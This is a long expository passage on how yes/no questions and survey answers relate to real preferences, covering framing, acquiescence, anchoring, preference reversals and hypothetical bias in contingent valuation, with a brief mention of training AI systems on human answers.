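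Jeffrey's rule also explains why someone can prefer a general description to an alternative without preferring every particular case under it. The first engineer prefers the job to staying, but he would rather stay than have the job turn out badly, so his "yes" to the recruiter does not mean he would go anywhere she sent him. Some early logics of preference included principles under which preferring "A or B" to C implies preferring A to C and B to C. In *Fundamental axioms for preference relations*, Bengt Hansson (1968) worked out what several such principles imply and concluded that preference obeys them "only in very restricted contexts (if ever)".

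### Other things equal

One way of comparing descriptions doesn't require probabilities. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2009), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson recalls telling his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table was better than a square table of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table was better than any square one. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus*, or "other things equal", preference.

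The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built this reading into *The Logic of Preference* in 1963. If someone prefers p to q, for any circumstance r that neither mentions, she must prefer p with r to q with r, and p without r to q without r. With ten such circumstances there are again 1,024 combinations, and a single reversal makes the statement of preference false. By this very strict standard, the woman who would rather drive to her sister's than stay at home when her father is well, and the reverse when he is ill, prefers neither to the other.

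A looser reading is "all else normal". Consider a man who likes red wine better than white but would take a safe glass of white over a poisoned glass of red. "I prefer red" is still true of him on both readings, because the equality reading compares poisoned red only with poisoned white, and the normality reading sets poison aside as abnormal. The readings differ if he likes white better with fish. "I prefer red" is then false on the equality reading, since he prefers white when both options come with fish, but still true on the normality reading if he rarely eats fish.

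The engineer's difficulty is deciding which things are the "other" ones. If he holds his friends, his language and the distance from his parents fixed, he is considering a job that no foreign employer could offer him. He might sincerely say "yes" and then turn down every real offer. Under Jeffrey's rule, changes in these things would count as part of taking the job, and the recruiter's sentence is compatible with either approach. People also combine such statements without noticing that they overlap. Sven Ove Hansson's *Constructing Combinative Preferences* (2009) contrasts rankings of mutually exclusive alternatives with ordinary talk, in which somebody may say he prefers orchestral music to chamber music. If he also prefers Baroque music to Romantic music, we can't tell from his two statements whether he would rather hear a Baroque trio or a Romantic symphony.

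### What "yes" expresses

A yes/no question divides the possible histories into those in which a sentence is true and those in which it is false, and the respondent says which set contains the actual history. The two sets can be very unequal. For "Do you prefer Copenhagen to Leeds?", the "no" set includes preferring Leeds, being indifferent, and never having compared them. An interviewer who records every "no" as a preference for Leeds rules out the last two possibilities, although the respondent's answer is consistent with both.

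The meaning of a question that contains "or" depends on the speaker's tone of voice, which is lost on a printed questionnaire. Roelofsen and Farkas (2015), in *Polarity particle responses as a window onto the interpretation of questions*, discuss a woman who wants to write to a Russian named Igor and asks whether he speaks English or French. If her voice rises on both languages, "no" is a complete answer, but a bare "yes" leaves her wondering which language to write in. If her voice falls on "French", she assumes that he speaks one of them, and neither "yes" nor "no" makes sense.

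Negation makes even the simplest questions ambiguous. *Response particles as propositional anaphors* (Krifka, 2013) treats "yes" and "no" as words that, like pronouns, refer back to something already mentioned. "Would you take the job?" introduces one proposition they can refer to, while "Would you not take the job?" introduces two, that the engineer would take it and that he would not. A "yes" to the second question could affirm either.

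Roelofsen and Farkas report an experiment by the linguists Kramer and Rawlins in which participants read short scenes. In one, a manager knows that John never went on holiday, and a colleague asks, "Did John not take his vacation?" The manager replies with only "yes" or "no", and participants judged whether the reply was true. When the question was positive, they understood the replies as expected. When it was negative, their judgements were much more divided, and they more often took both "yes" and "no" to confirm that John had *not* gone. So if an interviewer asks people whether they would not take a job, some who say "yes" and some who say "no" may both mean that they would refuse it.

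Unlike English, French has a separate word, *si*, for contradicting a negative statement. *YesNo1*, a research project led by Krifka and Sophie Repp, starts from the observation that speakers of different languages prefer different interpretations of "yes" and "no" as replies to negative sentences. Translating a negative question can therefore change what a bare "yes" means. This problem is easy to avoid by asking the question positively or having people answer in a full sentence.

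### Allowing and forbidding

An interviewer who avoids "not" may still have to choose between a positive verb and a negative one. In a study the pollster Donald Rugg reported in 1941, one group of Americans was asked whether their country should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group was asked whether it should forbid them. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75 percent of the first group opposed allowing the speeches, but only 54 percent of the second favoured forbidding them. If the groups were alike, at least 21 percent of people would have said "no" to both questions. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

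Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh review the research that followed Rugg's in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (2013). Attempts to replicate Rugg's result found effects that varied in size and even direction, but a 1999 meta-analysis by Holleman found that people are generally more likely to say "no" to "forbid" than "yes" to "allow". The average effect was large, but effects varied so much between experiments that some new ones should be expected to show the opposite. For other pairs of words, researchers more often found a bias towards agreement. In a 1967 study, for instance, people were more willing on most items to agree with a favourable claim, such as that advertising leads to better products, than to disagree with the unfavourable version.

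Those studies differed in their words, topics and respondents, so Kamoen and colleagues ran twelve experiments that kept the words fixed. People read a text in Dutch and then rated it on a scale, with the questions worded positively ("The text is personal"), negatively ("The text is impersonal") or as a choice between the two poles. For five of the thirteen word pairs, respondents were reliably more likely to reject the negative description than to accept the positive one. They rated a text 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven, when asked how impersonal it was. The ratings varied more than that between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.81. The other eight pairs showed no reliable overall difference between positive and negative wordings, so researchers cannot apply one correction to all negative wordings.

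The difference could arise at either of two stages. The verb might make people consult a different attitude, or it might change how they turn the same attitude into an answer. Holleman (1999) set out to determine which in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*. Her later article *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* concludes that people translate similar attitudes differently into answers to the two questions, which are equally valid measures. We can represent each person's attitude as a number from −10 (strongly against the speeches) to 10 (strongly in favour). If people say "yes, allow" only above 3 and "yes, forbid" only below −3, everybody in between answers "no" to both questions. These answers are consistent, because a person may think that the government should leave the speakers alone without endorsing them.

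*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments, with 655 participants in all, in which people considered whether to forbid or to allow something (genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places) and read arguments on both sides. Those who had the "forbid" version moved further from their initial opinions. This result is compatible with Holleman's account, which explains how people answer a question, because these participants also had arguments to weigh while they had the question in mind. A verb could have no effect on attitudes during a short interview and still affect them over a long referendum campaign.

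### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known wording effect comes from a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A country expects an unusual disease to kill 600 people and must choose between two programmes. In one version, the first programme will save 200 people, and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this version, 72 percent of participants chose the first programme. In the other version, 400 people will die under the first programme, and the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Only 22 percent chose the first programme in this version, although saving 200 out of 600 people seems to be the same as letting 400 die.

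The effect is real but probably smaller than those figures suggest. In 2014 Many Labs, a collaboration of psychologists who repeat well-known experiments, published results from more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The effect was in the same direction as in the original study but about half as large.

Psychologists call a feature of the presentation a *frame* if it changes people's responses without changing the alternatives. Some of them doubt that the two versions present the same alternatives, because a speaker's choice of words can carry information. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed in 2003 that people are more likely to call a glass half full if it was empty before, and that listeners who hear "half full" tend to infer that it was. Someone who hears a politician ask whether to "forbid" speeches may likewise infer that they are already taking place. In Jeffrey's terms, the wording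 has changed the probabilities of the histories given the sentence, so a reasonable person with fixed utilities can give different answers.

The disease problem may involve an inference of this sort. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, just as someone who says she has two chairs to lend may own four. Suppose a participant reads it that way and expects about 250 survivors. If he also reads "400 people will die" as at least 400, he may expect about 450 deaths, which leaves 150 survivors. The gamble saves 200 on average in both versions. To save the most lives, he would therefore choose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, which is the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found.

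David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect vanished when he told people that the numbers were exact. Two years later, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin explained the missing information to their participants, quizzed them on it, and still found a robust effect among those who had understood that saving 200 meant losing 400. These conflicting results make it hard to say how much of the original effect came from how people interpreted the wording, but the later experiment is strong evidence that interpretation doesn't account for all of it. Missing information also can't excuse a person who sees both versions side by side, agrees that they describe the same programmes, and still chooses differently.

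### Clearer questions

Survey researchers can address much of this by defining their terms, letting interviewers explain them, and testing questions on a few people first. Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested the value of explanations in 1997 with telephone interviews about invented households, for which they knew the correct answers. One question was whether somebody had bought household furniture, when the only purchase might be a floor lamp. Some respondents counted a lamp as furniture, but the survey's official definition excluded it. When the facts clearly fitted the question, almost everybody answered correctly. In the awkward cases, 28 percent of answers were correct when interviewers had to read out the question and leave its meaning to the respondent, and 87 percent were correct when they could explain the official definitions. Interviews with explanations took more than three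 times as long.

So explanations can work very well, but these respondents were reporting facts under definitions that the survey's designers were entitled to choose. A recruiter can also define "abroad" as Copenhagen and state the salary. She will then get an answer about Copenhagen at that salary, which may be more useful than an answer to her original question but doesn't answer that question more accurately. She can only specify details that she knows might matter, and she won't learn from testing the question on twenty other engineers that this one has a father who cannot travel. She could also quote the proportion of earlier recruits who were happy there, but this engineer may have reasons to think he is unlike them.

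Researchers who want to train AI systems on people's answers face the same choice of wording. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that "Do you prefer A or B?" may be less accurate than the same question with "in light of argument S" added, but it presents this as a possibility to test, without data. A good argument might well remind the engineer of an outcome he had overlooked, but somebody has to choose the argument, and true arguments about Danish salaries and Danish winters could move him in opposite directions.

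## How a person arrives at yes or no

Even if the recruiter has worded her question well and the engineer has understood it, he still has to produce an answer, usually within a few seconds. The standard account of how people do this comes from the psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000). They divide the work into four parts: the respondent works out what the question asks, retrieves relevant material from memory, combines it into a judgement, and fits the judgement to the answers that the interviewer allows. The engineer might remember a cousin who was lonely in Oslo and a friend who came back rich, and arrive at something like "probably, if it isn't for more than two years", which he then has to turn into "yes" or "no".

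People sometimes skip some of the four parts. Someone who has thought about emigrating for years may recall a conclusion he reached long ago. A bored respondent may go straight from hearing the question to giving the easiest reply, which the psychologist Jon Krosnick calls *satisficing*.

The last step, turning a judgement into an answer, can distort even a careful judgement. Holleman attributed the difference between "forbid" and "allow" questions to this step, where people turn the same attitude into two kinds of answer. Respondents may also use the permitted answers to express something the question didn't ask about. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes research by David Gal and Derek Rucker, who traced one bias in consumer surveys to people's frustration at not being asked about what mattered to them.

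### The same man on two days

People often answer the same question differently when asked again. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) gives two typical examples in which only about half of respondents gave the same answer six months later, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people whose answers change have no opinion and choose almost at random, out of politeness to the interviewer. His critics replied that these people have stable attitudes that vague questions measure badly.

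Zaller and Feldman reject both explanations. In their model, most people have reasons to favour each side of most issues, called *considerations*. People answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance, but recent thoughts are more likely to.

To apply the model to the engineer, suppose that five considerations bear on a job abroad: the salary (+3), learning a language (+2), his career (+1), his friends (−2) and his father, who cannot travel (−6). Each day three of the five come to mind, and every set of three is equally likely. On Monday he thinks of the salary, the language and his friends. The average is (3 + 2 − 2)/3 = 1, so he says "yes". On Thursday he thinks of the salary, his career and his father, which average (3 + 1 − 6)/3 ≈ −0.7, so he says "no".

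There are ten possible sets, and only the four that leave out his father produce a "yes". The chance that he gives the same answer on two separate days is therefore 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, even though what he cares about hasn't changed. If the recruiter begins by asking about his parents, so that his father always comes to mind, he will say "no" every time.

Earlier questions can have large effects of this kind in real surveys. Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37 percent of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73 percent were willing if they had first considered whether Russia should admit American reporters. The earlier question presumably brought fairness to mind.

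To test the model, Zaller and Feldman used 1987 interviews with 457 people in May and 360 in June about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Interviewers asked half the sample to talk about the issue before answering, and about three quarters of that half showed some sign of conflict. In May, one teacher emphatically favoured more government spending because schools needed the money. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

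The other half of the sample answered first and then reported what had gone through their minds. Their remarks had an average correlation of 0.70 with their answers, compared with 0.40 for remarks made beforehand. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this gap to errors in recording the answers. But someone who has just said "yes" also has a motive to remember reasons for saying it, so the higher figure may overstate how far the thoughts produced the answer. Zaller and Feldman concede that these correlations cannot establish causation. The model also fits some people better than others, since a person who recalls a settled opinion doesn't need to average anything.

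### Saying yes to anything

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" whatever the question says. In 2023 the political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts published a test of it using 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. They randomly gave each respondent either a statement or its opposite. Without acquiescence, the proportion who accept a statement should match the proportion who reject its opposite. On all but one question, more people accepted the statement than rejected its opposite. In the most extreme American example, 64 percent accepted that the director of the FBI had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22 percent rejected the claim that he had not.

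Most of these questions concerned facts, but some asked for value judgements. For example, 80 percent agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, while only 52 percent disagreed that they "need not" accept one. People's trouble with negatives may explain some of the difference, and it makes even a sincere "no" hard to interpret. Hill and Roberts also found acquiescence when they paid people for correct answers.

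Their findings about who acquiesces have been less secure. Hill and Roberts (2025) issued a correction after learning that the survey company had coded missing education data for 14 respondents as −3105. With those people removed, the bias appeared to be greatest among the most educated, the reverse of what decades of research would predict. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* attributes this result to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, based on a replication with more than 5,000 people in August 2025. Acquiescence averaged about 12 percentage points on the platform Hill and Roberts had used, but about 5 points on a panel with better quality control, where it had no relation to education. Many of the extra agreements on the first platform therefore probably came from people who were hardly reading the questions.

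Acquiescence is a particular problem for the definitional reading of the identification thesis, which holds that saying "yes" is all there is to preferring. Someone who says "yes" to everything will say "yes" when asked whether he prefers tea to coffee, and also when asked whether he prefers coffee to tea. On the definitional reading he has both preferences, but preferring tea to coffee rules out preferring coffee to tea.

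Researchers can ask half the sample each version and average the results, as Hill and Roberts recommend, but this can leave a large error. Suppose that 10 percent of people prefer Leeds to Copenhagen, the rest prefer Copenhagen, and 30 percent of each group say "yes" to anything. Then 37 percent will say that they prefer Leeds (the 30 percent, plus a tenth of the other 70), and only 7 percent will say that they don't prefer Copenhagen. The average is 22 percent, more than twice the true figure. Hill and Roberts's method assumes that acquiescence distorts both versions equally, which they acknowledge they have not tested. In this example it adds 27 points to one version and takes 3 from the other, because it only changes the answers of people who would otherwise say "no", and more people would say "no" to preferring the less popular city. Asking "Which do you prefer, Copenhagen or Leeds?"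 is simpler, since neither answer is more agreeable than the other.

### Laws that do not exist

People will also answer questions about things they cannot have an opinion on. George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had made up. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), citing their 1980 article, reports that 33 percent took a side.

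Most of these people will admit that they have no view if the interviewer makes it easy. HuffPost describes an experiment in which Bishop's team let respondents say they hadn't thought much about the issue, and the share giving an opinion on the Act fell from 24 to 4 percent. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) attributes such opinions largely to the pressure to answer created by how interviewers ask questions and handle "don't know". The pressure can also arise without an interviewer in the room. *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* (Jones) reports that when the polling company YouGov put the question to a British sample, 9 percent favoured repeal and 9 percent opposed it.

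Smith distinguishes several ways people arrive at a yes or no about an invented law. Occasionally they confuse it with a real one. Some answer blindly to hide their ignorance. Many others guess what the law does from its name and answer according to their general attitude toward laws of that kind. His example is a real but obscure law, the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents seem to have taken it for a measure against inflation and supported it because they supported such measures.

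Answers of this last kind are far from random. In HuffPost's own poll with YouGov, which offered an "unsure" option, only 15 percent gave an opinion on repealing the invented Act. But among those who first read that President Obama wanted to repeal it, 39 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats disagreed with him. Among those who read that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans disagreed. These answers are good evidence of what people thought of Obama or Republicans in Congress, but not of their preferences about the Act, since it did not exist.

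Giving people the option not to take a side also has a drawback, because some who choose it do have an opinion. Smith examined national election surveys that recorded why people did not take a side. About a third of them in 1956, and two fifths in 1960, said they were unsure or that it depended. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, such people may have many considerations that balance each other.

### The number in the question

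When a question names an amount, that amount can also influence the answer, because people's estimates and valuations tend to move towards a number they have just considered. This tendency is called *anchoring*. Any method that closes in on a value through a series of yes/no questions has to start with some amount, and that choice can affect the final value.

In *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, Burone and Leitner (2025) studied how much consumption people would give up for perfect health. They surveyed 1,494 people in Spain and kept 1,184 after removing careless responses and people who already reported perfect health. Each person chose between their present life and a life in perfect health with less to spend. The first offer cut their consumption by 12.5, 25 or 50 percent, chosen at random. After a second offer, higher or lower depending on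 the reply, everyone stated the exact amount they would give up.

The starting point affected how much people were willing to sacrifice. By their yes/no choices, 46 percent of those who started low were willing to sacrifice more than a quarter of their consumption, compared with 60 percent of those who started in the middle and 69 percent of those who started high. When people stated an exact amount, those who started low offered on average about 7 percentage points less of their consumption than the middle group, and those who started high offered about 10 points more. Burone and Leitner estimate that raising the first offer by 10 points raised the stated amount by 3 or 4 points, while the second offer had no clear effect. The high offer had less influence on university graduates and on people who said they could imagine the situation clearly.

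Respondents may have reasoned that researchers would only suggest a plausible price for perfect health. If so, part of the effect is a sensible inference from the question, like inferring from "half full" that the glass was empty before. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec designed an experiment, published in 2003, that rules out this inference. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy various goods at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The students knew that the digits were arbitrary and that they might really have to buy the goods. Those with digits in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

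Yet the students valued the items sensibly relative to each other, putting a keyboard above a trackball and a rare wine above an ordinary one. In further experiments, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. An arbitrary first figure shifted all the amounts they named, but they still asked for more money for longer noises. Ariely and his co-authors called this *coherent arbitrariness*. It implies that orderly answers are weak evidence that a person had a valuation before the interview, because the first answer could be arbitrary and the rest could follow from it.

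Later experiments have mostly found less arbitrariness. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that anchors had little or no effect on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the noise experiments and found a much weaker effect, which they could not distinguish from zero. Oscar Bergman and colleagues did find anchoring on social security digits in Sweden in 2010, but it was weaker than in the original experiment. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found in a large sample that a transparently random price had no effect on what people would accept for a bottle of wine. A number that obviously means nothing therefore seems to have a small and unreliable influence on valuations. The Spanish results suggest that numbers that might mean something,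 the kind interviewers normally use, have more influence.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Anchoring moves a single valuation up or down. Two ways of asking can also put the same alternatives in opposite orders, as the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971. They paired bets with nearly equal expected winnings. One bet in each pair offered a very good chance of a modest prize, and the other a poor chance of a large one. A pair from a later experiment shows the idea:

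- The *safe bet* wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1. It is worth $3.86 on average.
- The *long shot* wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. It is worth $3.85 on average.

Many people choose the safe bet over the long shot when asked which they would rather play. Yet many of the same people put a higher price on the long shot when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Suppose a man chooses the safe bet but asks $3.80 for it and $6 for the long shot. If those prices are what the bets are worth to him, he should refuse $5 for the long shot and accept $5 for the safe bet. He then ranks the long shot above $5 and $5 above the safe bet, so by transitivity he prefers the long shot, which contradicts his choice.

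Lichtenstein and Slovic observed this *preference reversal* repeatedly. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer. They later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result as it applied to economics. In a 1979 article, they listed about a dozen possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, indifference between the bets, and people behaving oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They then designed experiments to rule out most of these explanations, but the reversals persisted. People who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56 percent of the time when the bets were hypothetical and 70 percent of the time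 when real money was at stake.

To give people a reason to state honest prices, Grether and Plott drew a random offer, and anyone whose price was below it sold the bet for that offer. In the 1980s, Charles Holt, and separately Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, objected that this procedure rewards honesty only for people who satisfy the independence axiom. Someone who makes Allais's choices violates that axiom, and so might state misleading prices despite having transitive preferences.

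In a 1990 study, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used a payment scheme that avoids this problem. They also added a sure amount of cash between a person's two prices, like the $5 above, and had people choose between each bet and the cash. If somebody chooses the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safe bet, his choices form a loop. But if he chooses the cash over either bet, his choices are consistent and his price for the long shot is too high, since he asked $6 for a bet that he gave up for $5. Only about 10 percent of the reversals were loops. About two thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone.

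Their explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people naming one concentrate on the amounts they could win. They start from an amount like the $16 and do not lower it enough. The chance of winning has more influence when people choose between bets. These results are more encouraging for yes/no questions than for questions that require a number, because the direct choices were mostly consistent with each other. But choosing between bets is not obviously a neutral method either. If attention shifts with the task, the attention people give to probabilities when they choose also depends on the task.

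### Constructed or discovered

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded that people often have no ranking of the bets until somebody asks for one. On his view, they form a preference during the questioning, based on whatever the method makes prominent. Different methods therefore produce different preferences rather than revealing an existing one.

Plott eventually accepted that the reversals were real, but his *discovered preference hypothesis*, published in 1996, holds that people do have consistent preferences, though they need practice to find out what they are. In an unfamiliar task they act on impulse. With repetition, real incentives and feedback, their behaviour comes to reflect what they want. On this view, students who price a strange bet once in a laboratory are still acting on impulse.

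Under both views, a person's first answers may be odd, so a single interview cannot decide between them. The views differ on what should happen as people gain experience. If people discover their preferences, each person should settle on the same values whatever anchor they started from or procedure they learned through, and those values should hold when measured another way. If people construct their preferences, the values they settle on should depend on the anchor and the procedure. Answers that become consistent are not enough to show discovery, because answers built on an arbitrary anchor can also be consistent with one another, a pattern called coherent arbitrariness.

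Some of the evidence favours Plott. In experiments published in 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people whose preferences reversed. The experimenters sold each person one bet, exchanged it for the other and bought that back for less, so the person lost money every round. The reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. James Cox and Grether reported in 1996 that the usual pattern of reversals also faded over five rounds of an auction with real money and immediate feedback.

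However, a person who keeps losing money by reversing may only be learning to state a lower price for the long shot, which would make him consistent without teaching him what he wants. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden looked for such effects in repeated auctions and reported in 2003 that people's bids moved towards the prices they had just seen. It is hard to explain this as people discovering their preferences, since the price strangers pay for a lottery with known odds does not show a person how much he would enjoy owning it. Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Starmer found in 2009 that market experience removed the familiar reversal and then produced the opposite one, which should not have happened if practice simply revealed stable preferences. Practice changes answers, but these auctions give little reason to think that it always moves them towards a preference the person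 already had.

The answer may well differ from one kind of choice to another. The online essay *Preferences are confusing* points out that people learn quickly whether they like a food, because the feedback is immediate and they can try many foods. With a job, feedback takes months and is hard to separate from everything else in life. Someone may be tired because of the work or because of mould in the flat, and few people try enough jobs to tell which. A reader of the essay replied that people often have no meaningful preference about things they haven't met, and sometimes none about things they know well until they do the work of deciding. This reply is close to Slovic's view, while the essay's account of food fits Plott's.

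The recruiter's question is on the difficult side of this division. The engineer may move abroad only once in his life, without the repetition that Plott's hypothesis relies on. Even if he has a preference to discover, he will probably not discover it until he has moved to Copenhagen, months after the recruiter needs his answer.

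## Whether a hypothetical yes predicts a real choice

The recruiter could check the engineer's answer by offering him the job and seeing whether he signs. Economists have run many such checks, because governments use hypothetical questions to value things that nobody sells. In *contingent valuation*, a survey describes a change, such as cleaner water in a lake, and asks people whether they would pay a stated amount for it. Interest in the method grew after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989 and lawyers had to value damage to animals and shoreline that most Americans would never see. In 1993 a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government to ask people how they would vote on a proposal with a known cost.

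### One price for each person

The usual format is the *single binary choice*. Each respondent sees one price, A, which the researcher picks at random from a list, and says yes or no. A person's *willingness to pay* is the largest amount they would give up to obtain something, so someone who answers correctly says "yes" exactly when that amount is at least A. The proportion who say "yes" at each price then estimates

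Pr(yes) = Pr(willingness to pay ≥ A).

Each answer shows only whether one person's value is above or below one price. The survey therefore measures how values are spread across a population but shows little about any individual's value.

Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, work through a textbook example about buying poor farmland and letting it return to wetland for migrating birds. (SBC stands for single binary choice.) There are ten prices from $5 to $50, and the proportion saying "yes" falls from 91 percent at the lowest to 2 percent at the highest. With 100 answers at each price, the curve that fits best is

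Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.80 − 0.14A))).

Half the people say "yes" at the price A where 2.80 − 0.14A = 0, so the median is 2.80/0.14 = $20. The curve is symmetrical around that price, so the mean is also $20. Five other methods of calculating the figure give between $18 and $21.

Whitehead and colleagues reanalysed 120 data sets from real surveys, reported in 51 articles. In 22 percent of the comparisons between two prices, a larger share of people said "yes" to the higher price. This doesn't mean anyone was irrational, because each person saw only one price. Whitehead and colleagues think it may be sampling error, which is plausible because an average of only 71 people saw each price. If the true proportion saying "yes" falls from 50 to 45 percent between two prices, two groups of 71 will show a rise about a quarter of the time.

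The calculation that gave $20 can also give a negative number. Suppose another survey produces a curve with −0.4 in place of 2.80 and 0.02 in place of 0.14. Only 40 percent of people would accept the wetland for nothing, and the price at which half say "yes" is −0.4/0.02 = −$20, as if the typical person wanted compensation. Such estimates were negative in 18 percent of the data sets. A common correction ignores the part of the curve at prices below zero and gives a mean of about $26 from the same answers. Whitehead and colleagues consider this correction statistically invalid.

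A similar difficulty arises near the top of the price range, where an average of 23 percent still said "yes". Their answers do not show whether they would have paid a little more or ten times as much. Across all the data sets, which used different currencies, a method that counts only what people definitely accepted gave an average value of 332, while two other methods gave more than 1,000. These problems would remain even if every respondent answered correctly. Larger samples reduce them, as does a second question at a different price, but the first price can then act as an anchor.

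### How large the gap is

*Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would do or pay and what they do when the choice is real. Researchers usually measure it by asking two groups the same question, one hypothetically and one with real money at stake, and dividing the first group's average by the second's. Early results varied. Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein found that people overstated what they would pay for hunting permits, but Mark Dickie and colleagues found in 1987 that hypothetical and real values for pints of strawberries agreed.

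In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet compared 29 experiments and estimated that hypothetical answers overstated real values by an average factor of about 3. In 2005 Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, reported a median ratio of hypothetical to real value of 1.35, based on 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio in their data was 2.60, much closer to the earlier estimate, because a few very large ratios, one of them above 25, raised the mean but barely affected the median.

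The average ratio can depend heavily on the kind of average used. If five invented studies had ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 8, the median would be 1.35 and the mean 2.61. The geometric mean, in which an estimate of twice the true value cancels one of half the true value, would be 1.81. Kanya and colleagues (2019) found a similar gap in 159 real comparisons, where a simple average of the ratios was 3.2 but a statistical model that pooled the studies gave 1.79.

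Reviewers also differ in which studies they include. Murphy and colleagues left out studies that used different methods for the hypothetical and real questions. Two extreme ratios in List and Gallet's data came from a study of how much compensation people would accept. It used an auction for the real amounts but let people name any figure for the hypothetical ones, so the change of method could account for part of the gap. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, looked only at things companies sell and found an average overstatement of 21 percent, with more for expensive products. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, covered 131 studies of all kinds, including unpublished ones. Crane (2018) reports in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* that hypothetical amounts were almost double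 the real ones overall. Hu warned that even this might be too low, since people in an experiment that imitates a shop may know they are being watched.

In some of the studies, researchers had already tried to remove the bias. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) gathered 462 comparisons from 87 studies, with a mean ratio of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. The mean was 1.42 where researchers had used a remedy and 2.52 where they had not. A review's average therefore depends partly on the share of its comparisons made with a remedy.

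Murphy and colleagues found that the ratio of hypothetical to real payments rises with the hypothetical amount. Their model predicts almost no bias when people say they would pay $10, and a ratio of 2 when they say $32.50. People may well overstate more when the sums are large, since they could not afford to pay them in reality. But part of the pattern would appear anyway, because a study whose hypothetical figure is high by chance will also have a high ratio.

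### Votes that count

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves think most of this evidence concerns the wrong kind of question. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011), they call a question *consequential* if the person answering believes the answer may influence a decision they care about. If laboratory subjects know their answers will have no effect, every answer serves them equally well, and economic theory makes no prediction about what they will say. Carson and Groves regard most public policy surveys as consequential, because nobody would pay for a survey and then plainly ignore it.

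Economists can say when people have an incentive to answer a consequential question truthfully. Suppose a town votes on whether to fund a wetland, and everyone must pay $20 in tax if more than half vote "yes". Consider a voter who values the wetland at v dollars. If the other votes have already settled the matter, her vote changes nothing. If her vote decides it, a "yes" gains her v − 20 dollars and a "no" gains her nothing. She can therefore never do better than to vote "yes" when v is above 20 and "no" when it is below. Economists call a procedure *incentive compatible* when answering truthfully is each person's best policy in this sense.

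If the vote is advisory and the council follows it only with probability p, a deciding "yes" is worth p(v − 20). This has the same sign as v − 20 for every p above zero, so voters still do best by answering honestly, even if their vote has only a small chance of influencing the council. At p = 0, a "yes" is worth zero for every v, and voters no longer have this reason to be honest.

The argument requires that everybody has to pay if the proposal passes, and that the vote does not affect any other offer. A survey about donations meets neither condition. Someone who is asked whether he would give $50 for the wetland can say "yes" to encourage a fundraising campaign and then leave his neighbours to donate. The survey overstates what the wetland is worth to people like him, and the donations understate it, so Carson and Groves deny that the gap between them is a measure of the survey's error.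 A survey about a new product creates a similar incentive to say "yes", because that answer makes the firm more likely to sell the product, and the respondent can decide later whether to buy it.

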